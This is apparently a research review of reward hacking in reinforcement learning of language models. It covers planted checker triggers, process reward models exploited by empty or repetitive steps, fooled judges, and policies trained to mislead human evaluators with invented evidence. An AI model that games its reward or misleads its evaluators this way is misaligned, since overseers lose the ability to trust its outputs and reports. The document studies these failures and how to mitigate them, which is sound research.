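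Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly. The standard deviation of the true reward is then 0.4, so a correct response has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If 30% of the responses containing a trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If only 15% are correct, the conditional advantage is −0.125.

These values are close to some the researchers measured. They trained OLMo in a separate run for each of 51 three-word triggers, choosing phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. The table shows the invented example at two frequencies, each beside the most similar real trigger. A false reward here is a reward for a wrong response.

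| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | False rewards per 1,000 responses | Share of correct responses with the trigger | Similar real trigger | Its final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | +0.25 | 42 | 9% | "add the first" | 0.72 |
| 12% | +0.25 | 84 | 18% | "to the result" | 0.68 |
| 6% | −0.125 | 51 | 4.5% | "let me verify" | 0.89 |
| 12% | −0.125 | 102 | 9% | "reason step by" | 0.02 |

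In every row, the 200 correct responses per 1,000 also earn rewards, and these genuine rewards can make the trigger phrase more or less common. When the conditional advantage is positive, the trigger is more common among correct responses than among all responses (9% against 6%, or 18% against 12%), so genuine and false rewards both spread it, even when it starts out rare. The policy eventually uses the trigger all the time and stops learning, but it keeps the good behaviors that accompanied it.

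With a negative conditional advantage, genuine rewards favour responses without the trigger, while false rewards favour the trigger. At a frequency of 6%, there are about four genuine rewards for each false one, and the policy can learn arithmetic before the trigger spreads. At 12%, the ratio is about two to one, and in the corresponding real run the policy adopted the trigger and accuracy fell almost to zero. This calculation explains the direction of each effect but can't locate the tipping point.

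*Checking the Checkers* summarises the rule as conditional advantage multiplied by frequency, but this product doesn't fit the four real cases. It is slightly negative for both "let me verify" (−0.008) and "reason step by" (−0.017), yet these runs had the best and worst results of the four, respectively. The collapse in the "reason step by" run is also a somewhat special case, because that phrase is part of the prompt. The policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without ever answering, which most other common phrases would not encourage.

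Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger didn't harm it. Accepting near-misses only caused a plateau in the base models, but it made this model's performance collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement.

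### Initial error rates as a guide

A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues changed a checker to accept near-misses only above the right answer, or only below it, instead of on both sides. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the final results were worse than with the two-sided tolerance, especially for OLMo.

The likely reason is that one-sided errors change which estimate is most likely to be rewarded. If the checker accepts answers from 71.7 to 87.6, a policy that can only estimate the sum has the best chance of reward when it aims for the middle of that range, which is the right answer. If the checker accepts only 79.6 to 87.6, the policy has the best chance when it aims for about 83.6, which is wrong.

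Youden's $J$ doesn't predict these results either. The checkers with word triggers never reject a correct answer, so $J$ is one minus the false positive rate. For a rare trigger, $J$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the policy learns to use the trigger. A $J$ of 0 is consistent with the plateau, where learning stops. But $J$ never becomes negative, so the threshold that held for random flips would not have predicted a collapse.

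How often the checker rewards the trigger also matters. When it rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen began to collapse but started recovering at about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all and learned almost as well as with a correct checker.

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the true reward, so it stays the same however often the trigger is rewarded. A better explanation is that code with invented output earned only 0.5 on average at that rate, while a correct solution always earned 1. A policy that solved more than half the problems would therefore lose reward by switching to such code. When the trigger was rewarded every time, the code earned as much as a correct solution and took less skill.

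Systematic errors can interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, giving the rule priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

### Alternating with a correct checker

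Egashira and colleagues then replaced the altered checker with the correct one on some steps. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. In the "python" run, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, but using it on one step in two prevented the collapse.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger, and the false positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The altered checker then gave every response the same reward, so only the correct checker affected what the policy learned. With "python", the policy first has to unlearn a behaviour that conflicts with solving the problem, and the nine steps that reinforce this behaviour outweigh the one that corrects it.

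### Errors without a general trigger

The word "Certainly" earns a reward on every question, whereas many real systematic errors apply to only one question, such as a wrong entry in an answer key. A policy can collect the reward for that entry, but this doesn't teach it a way to earn undeserved reward on other questions.

Zhu and Kang took their wrong reference answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes and trained the same model on them. They first removed the correct answers that had contaminated earlier work, which made up 16.4% of the total, and were left with 12,769 problems. Compared with clean training, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

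The policy easily matched these wrong answers because it already tended to produce them. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct reference answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens the model's existing mistakes and reduces its exploration. The trained policy did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1% worse with several. It also did no better than a policy rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, so its gain on single attempts probably came from learning the format.

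Wrong reference answers did more harm when they were unrelated to the model's mistakes. When the reference answers were random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. The model's own wrong answers at least tend to follow from partly sensible reasoning, whereas a response matches a random integer only by luck.

Incomplete unit tests also cause errors tied to particular problems. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per problem) or an extended set (about 105 per problem). Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

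Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the policies did almost equally well on new problems. Policies trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher on those problems, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Only 47.57% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were confirmed to be wrong, partly because the extended tests also have faults.

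The policy didn't seem to learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. The share of rewards that went to false positives stayed flat from the first steps, and it didn't grow in separate 800-step runs with two other small models. On most of the problems with persistent false positives, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and training with the weak tests didn't correct them.

This is good evidence that gaps in tests don't always lead to reward hacking, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. Training with either set of tests raised accuracy on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the gain. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might also learn exploits that the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not.

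### Hand-made triggers and learned stylistic preferences

A learned reward model's stylistic preferences resemble "Certainly" more than a gap in one problem's tests, because the same style can raise the score on many prompts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on reasoning and knowledge questions and found that all of them preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers stated with doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. This preference for confident wording shifts the score but doesn't guarantee full marks.

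Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a bonus of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a language model judge scoring the responses. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if a response had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

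The timing depended on how the feature related to success early in training, much as conditional advantage would suggest. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful responses. The policy learned the two features with ratios above 1 at steps 68 and 116. Self-praise, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took until steps 478 and 460, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

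These late onsets make the result for "let me verify" less certain, because the runs with three-word triggers lasted at most 300 steps and a trigger that looked harmless might have spread later. But Egashira and colleagues report that rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage became rarer during training, which makes a late reversal less likely.

A stylistic bonus should harm learning less than a trigger that earns the maximum reward. If every response is tidy, a reward model that also gives some weight to correctness still scores the correct ones higher, so learning can continue. The self-praise bonus left the judge's original score in place, and performance did not come close to a total collapse.

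In other ways, learned reward models look worse than altered checkers. An altered checker stops affecting the policy once every response earns 1, but a reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so its errors can keep changing the policy. Occasionally using a correct checker might therefore help less with a reward model than it did on arithmetic.

Reward models also have more than one bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), deployed reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. If that also holds for the policy's own responses, most of these features have a positive conditional advantage, and a plateau is more likely than a collapse. Length is the best-known of these features, and the paper cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference in the data for longer responses.

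Egashira and colleagues' policies had trouble exploiting length. When the checker rewarded any response within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3. But a narrow range is hard for a policy to learn to hit, because a response earns nothing extra until its length falls inside. If a reward model instead scores each longer response a little higher, the policy can increase its reward by gradually lengthening its responses.

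The policies also earned many genuine rewards on arithmetic, where their accuracy started at about 20% and could reach about 90%. On problems that a policy solves only 2% of the time, a trigger present in 12% of responses would produce about 118 false rewards per 1,000 responses, compared with 20 genuine ones. Correct reasoning would then compete much less with a stylistic preference than it did with "Certainly".

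## Training runs with real learned reward models on reasoning tasks

Experimenters don't know in advance which responses a learned reward model will misjudge, but they can see the effect of its errors by tracking the true reward, usually with an answer check that isn't used in training.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking without any human labels. One reward model, the "gold standard", took the place of the labelers. The researchers trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against those, and used the gold model's score as the true reward. As each policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

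$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain in true reward and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started as. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from.

The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as large. Since KL divergence is the square of $d$, a policy whose true reward peaks at a divergence of 10 would lose its whole gain by about 74. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the early gain as proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling it takes about four times the divergence.

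In this experiment, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given divergence, but it didn't measurably improve the true reward at that divergence. The penalty therefore seems to have offered little benefit over stopping training earlier.

The gold standard was itself a learned model of preferences, so it probably shared some blind spots with the reward models trained on its labels. It also couldn't verify whether a solution was correct. Some policies have failed much more abruptly than this smooth curve would suggest on reasoning tasks where answers were checked independently.

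### Step scores that add up

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned reward models improve training when correct answers are already rewarded. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. Every run rewarded correct final answers, and most added scores from an outcome or process reward model. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

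| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90 |
| Answer check only | 30.58 |
| Answer check and outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Answer check and PRM, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| Answer check and PRM with Clip | 30.30 |
| Answer check and PRM with Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer check and PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates the correctness that the answer check already measures. This run therefore doesn't show how well the model would have worked without that check.

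The process reward model (PRM) seriously damaged the policy even though correct answers were still rewarded. In one response about the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote five short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", without doing any of the work. The PRM scored each step between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78, almost as much as the 5 given for a correct answer. The policy then wrote steps of one word or an emoji, and its total reward reached 146.42.

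Some of the PRM's scores for these later steps were reasonable, such as 0.13 for a step that read "nothing". But PPO maximises the sum of the scores, so adding any step that scores above zero increases the reward. The failure came partly from the PRM's errors on the first five steps and partly from summing its scores.

Gao and colleagues' two fixes both limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.13 earns −0.77, so extra steps can only lose reward. Delta replaces each step's score with the difference between that score and the next one. For three scored steps followed by a final answer, the rewards add up to

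$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + r_3 = r_1$$

The total from any step onwards is that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, however many steps come in between.

With both fixes, the PRM no longer harmed training, but its information about individual steps raised the policy's score by only 0.86 points over training with the answer check alone. Results on five other Qwen models mostly agreed.

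### The minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models (PRMs). They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, as is usual, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before this training.

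The PURE method scores a solution by its worst step. Suppose the PRM gives 0.9 to a step that restates the problem, 0.8 to a plan and −0.5 to an incorrect calculation. If returns are sums of scores, each step gets its own score plus the scores of the steps after it. The three returns are then 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so training encourages the restatement and the plan and discourages the calculation. With the minimum, all three steps get −0.5, much as they would if a verifier had rejected the final answer.

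The table compares this solution with three alternatives. A correct calculation is assumed to score 0.7.

| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, plan, wrong calculation | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Restatement, plan, correct calculation | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Restatement and plan only | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Restatement and five plans | 4.9 | 0.8 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, a response with five plans and no calculation earns twice as much as a correct solution. Using the minimum step score instead removes this incentive to add steps. But stopping after the plan still earns slightly more than solving the problem, because each further step could receive a low score.

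Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking. When they summed the step rewards, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. When they used an unsuitable baseline that penalised responses for having more steps, it put everything into one very long step. When they took the minimum step reward, it eventually wrote only a short phrase such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. They explain that the PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that nothing follows.

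In the run that used only the PRM and the minimum, this last kind of hacking began at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, as measured by an answer check that Cheng and colleagues recorded but didn't use for training. The same problem appeared in all their runs trained without it.

Before that point, the policy had learned well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's best checkpoint averaged 48.3 on the five benchmarks, the same as a run trained only on answer checks. (The paper gives 49.3 for the PRM run, which doesn't match its five scores.) Runs with the PRM also needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But the PRM's scores were still rising, so someone who had only those scores wouldn't have known when to stop.

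Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3. Nearly all of the lead that these mixed rewards had over the answer-check run came from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the policy solved nine more. But the mixed rewards also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with the other two models, so the benefit is probably real. A small share of correct rewards also helped in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted triggers.

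An answer check can also reward bad responses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined it with doubled process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy had started to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

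### Wording that raises a step score

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Reward Under Attack*, that a policy could earn a high minimum step score by writing almost nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the reward was the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to stop after announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

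They also trained a policy with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and used its score for the last step as the reward. This policy wrote elaborate solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never passed 4%.

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to the 2025 AIME reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average reward to 0.472. This loss of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain from training, so that share of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may have come from mathematical content that the PRM scored highly and that didn't lead to correct answers, rather than from better reasoning.

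A test on fixed solutions would have given little sign of this. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. The two model sizes may respond differently, but rewording a typical solution also differs from rewording one produced by a policy after hundreds of updates toward the highest-scoring phrases.

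The low accuracy is harder to interpret. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3.3% is one problem, and a model this small might have learned little from such problems even with perfect rewards. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without correct reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the PRM's errors lowered accuracy.

### A judge that grades whole solutions

In *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the scorer had much more information. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response, and graded the response 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper calls this a process reward model because the grade reflects the reasoning, but the model grades the whole solution rather than individual steps. Its grade matched the majority of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 responses from the untrained policy.

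Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using this grade as the only reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The responses then became much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward approached its maximum of 1.

On hard problems, the collapsed policy tended to switch to an unrelated exercise. For one number theory problem, all three sampled responses began with relevant work, then drifted to the same exercise about two perpendicular vectors, solved it, and gave its answer as the final one. Tan and colleagues think the policy had memorised a neat solution that the judge often scored highly.

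The judge matched the annotators on 91.2% of responses overall and on 94.6% of the 332 with correct answers, which implies only about 85% agreement on the 168 with wrong answers. GRPO's normalization makes such errors worse, because a wrong response that gets half credit when every other response in its group gets none has the same advantage as if it had got full credit.

In addition to the problem with how the judge assessed long solutions, some responses may have been too long to fit within its token limit. The judge could process at most 8,192 tokens, including the problem, the reference solution, the response and its own analysis. The policy's responses grew to about 6,500 tokens on average and could be as long as 8,192.

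The same judge was useful when it compared only responses with correct answers. Tan and colleagues' method computes one advantage from an answer check on all responses, then adds a second from the judge's grades, normalized among the correct responses alone, so the judge's mistakes can never raise a wrong response's advantage. This raised the best OlympiadBench accuracy from 46.3% with the answer check alone to 51.3%.

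The grades seem to have provided real information about quality. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with random grades, accuracy ended at 37.4% to 38.5%, below the 43.0% reached with the answer check. Rewarding longer correct responses raised accuracy to a peak of 47.0%, but it then fell to 40.5%. In a matched run with the real grades, accuracy reached 49.7%. The judge's errors therefore did severe damage when they could make a wrong response score higher than a correct one, but were tolerable if they affected only the order of correct responses.

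### A better verifier that trained a worse policy

Some verifiers see the reference answer and only need to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it, which is easier than grading a solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using three versions of such a verifier. The first was a rule-based checker. The other two added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to reconsider the responses the checker rejected. One used the language model unchanged, and the other used it after extra training in verification. The table shows the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

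| Verifier | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Rule only | 55.0 |
| Rule and untrained model judge | 57.3 |
| Rule and trained model judge | 55.6 |

The untrained judge gained 2.3 points by accepting correct answers that the rule had rejected because of their unusual formats. The trained judge looked better in tests on fixed responses. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, compared with 49% for the untrained judge, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

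Huang and colleagues tracked the true reward by having GPT-4o check responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Around step 450, the trained judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. The true reward then fell steeply and training collapsed. The policy had learned to produce certain responses that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. On a second mathematics dataset, the trained judge lowered performance from 58.7 to 55.5.

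Only one of the two policies learned to exploit its judge, and the judges' ordinary error rates did not predict this. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that, on the dataset used for training, the trained and untrained judges each accepted roughly 2% of the wrong responses they saw. When the researchers deliberately tried to fool the judges, the success rates were also similar, averaging about 22% for the trained judge and 18% for the untrained one across six kinds of trick.

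Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the untrained judge's weaknesses. The success rates are so close that chance may also explain which policy found a weakness. Either way, the good result doesn't show that the untrained judge would be safe in a longer run or with a stronger policy.

Nearly all of these tricks failed against a third judge, xVerify-3B. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. It gives a verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. If so, the reasoning that makes a reward model more accurate on fixed responses could also make it easier to exploit. But xVerify-3B is also larger and was more accurate to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

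### Reward models that can't see the evidence

A reward model can also fail because it lacks the information it needs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would notice the errors of a policy trained with PPO, and the main dispute over the paper is about this kind of failure.

In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with either a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots or one trained on judgments of such arguments. In the other task, the policy wrote programs, and the reward came from the two easiest unit tests for each problem rather than a learned model. These tests imitated the simple ones that human evaluators tended to write. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer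 and ten to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the policies were correct. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained policies selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for wrong answers.

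Researchers who later examined the code found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, which the researchers estimated was not enough to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. With so little information, learning to persuade was nearly the only way for the policy to increase its reward.

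The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, the policy did barely better than guessing, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing passage therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the decline in the original experiment also depended on the older model or the prompts.

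Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators often don't have time to check a long source. This is true of some human feedback, but it means the reading experiments are evidence about reward models that can't check an answer, rather than about RLHF in general. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy, although they found that the original set-up had cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

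### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with rule-based rewards for correct answers, programs that passed tests, and use of a required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them to keep up with the policy would also have required a lot of computation and complicated the process.

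According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an earlier account gave further reasons for rejecting process reward models, including that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning and that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. DeepSeek also thought that rewards from a learned step scorer would inevitably lead to reward hacking.

The scale of the training makes this caution easier to understand. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained purely by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. Cheng and colleagues also used 512 responses per step, and their policy began to exploit its PRM at step 270, after about 138,000 responses. A reward model for DeepSeek's run would have had to score almost 40 times as many responses, from a much larger policy, without being exploited.

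DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule could replace them. It trained the helpfulness model only on questions that didn't involve reasoning, and chose preferred and rejected responses of similar length to limit length bias. During R1's training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so it had little influence on the preceding reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

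This account comes from a developer with a strong record, but it isn't a controlled comparison. It also dates from January 2025, and better reward models or methods such as PURE could change the conclusion.

### Errors that act together

When a policy fails under a real reward model, several errors usually contribute. The judge in *PAPO* may have overrated both long responses and neat but irrelevant endings, while GRPO magnified these errors. Experimenters can't switch off such errors one at a time, as they can with planted triggers. But they can change how training uses the scores, and that alone made a large difference when Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum.

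The early gains are also hard to attribute to the learned reward models, because nearly all the mathematics policies in these experiments were Qwen models, some of which improve even under random rewards. *PAPO* includes a run with random grades, which addresses this problem for its combined method but not for the run with the judge alone.

Most of the policies that failed had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it's unclear how larger ones would behave. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger policies overoptimized a reward model by about the same amount as smaller ones. Huang and colleagues expect stronger policies to find weaknesses that weaker ones miss. Both could be true, since a policy's size may have little effect on gradual drift towards overrated responses but a large effect on whether it finds a rare response that fools the judge.

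## Comparisons of policies trained under different reward models

Huang and colleagues trained a worse policy with the more accurate of their two judges, but two judges are too few to show whether that is typical. Other researchers have trained the same policy under many reward models to find out which of their properties predict how good the policy becomes.

### Reward variance and learning speed

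Two reward models can both score a correct solution above a wrong one but by very different margins, for example 0.9 to 0.1 or 0.51 to 0.49. If the policy generates the two solutions equally often, the reward variance is 0.16 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes learning slow, however accurate the scores are. If $t_\gamma$ is the training time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by $\gamma$, then

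$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is taken over the starting policy's responses and averaged over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network, but not on the reward model's accuracy. The bound holds for gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score.

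In the example, the variance is 1,600 times smaller under the second model, so the minimum training time is $1600^{1/3} \approx 12$ times as long. The actual slowdown can be greater. If the policy can write only these two solutions and there is no KL penalty, learning takes 40 times as long, because its speed is proportional to the gap between their rewards.

The proof shows that learning stays slow because both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are small. If only the initial gradient were small, it could grow quickly once training begins.

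Razin and colleagues also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. In their example, the reward model scores one good response far above all the others but ranks nearly all the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its ranking accuracy could be as low as 0.2%, yet the policy quickly learns to produce the good response. This proves only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones tend to train policies poorly. The result also applies only to training. When a reward model is used just to pick the best of several finished responses, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

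The theorem covers plain policy gradient. Low variance is probably a smaller problem under GRPO, because its normalization would make the two reward models in the example equivalent.

### One policy, seven rewards

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on general chat prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Scores from the reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback's stored responses. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They also trained the policy directly on ArmoRM's scores.

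| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, stored pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
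| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940, was an average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's own responses and other responses.

The correlation is negative only because of the squeezed reward model, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The correlations cover just six reward models, the squeezed one and five learned ones, and exclude the unaltered true reward. Among the five learned models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The paper's rank correlations imply that, for these five alone, on-policy accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain in true reward.

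The same figures imply that the reward model trained on an even mix of pairs produced the largest gain and the one trained only on stored pairs produced the smallest. The stored-pairs model did worse than even the squeezed reward, which had about a third of its variance. Yet it was the most accurate of the five learned models on stored responses, which benchmarks use.

In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The learned scores varied more across the policy's typical responses, which made the updates larger, and they were accurate enough that these updates pointed partly in the right direction. A higher learning rate might have given training on the true reward some of the same benefit. A learned reward also outperformed exact answer checking in Zhang and colleagues' policy filtration study.

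The advantage can reverse later in training because the learned reward's errors keep pushing the policy in the same wrong directions. The true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may then fall. Which reward looks best therefore depends on how long the policies are trained.

Which reward model works best also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the responses that one policy writes and give nearly equal scores to everything another policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models under four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

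### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance describes a reward model as a whole. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a paper that shares several authors with the work on variance, analyse what individual errors do. They treat the policy as assigning each response a number, called a logit, which a formula then converts into a probability. In the simplest case, where no two responses share any features, the logit $z(y)$ changes during training at the rate

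$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage. An error matters only to the extent that it changes this product for responses that the policy actually writes.

Some reward model errors are benign. If a poor response should score 0.1 but gets 0.3, and the policy's average score is 0.5, the response still has a negative advantage and loses probability. An error is not benign if it gives the best response a below-average score, and on a reasoning task every correct solution counts as a best response.

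Errors on improbable responses are benign too, but only for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the one that the true reward would have produced, up to time $T$, if the misjudged responses start with a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

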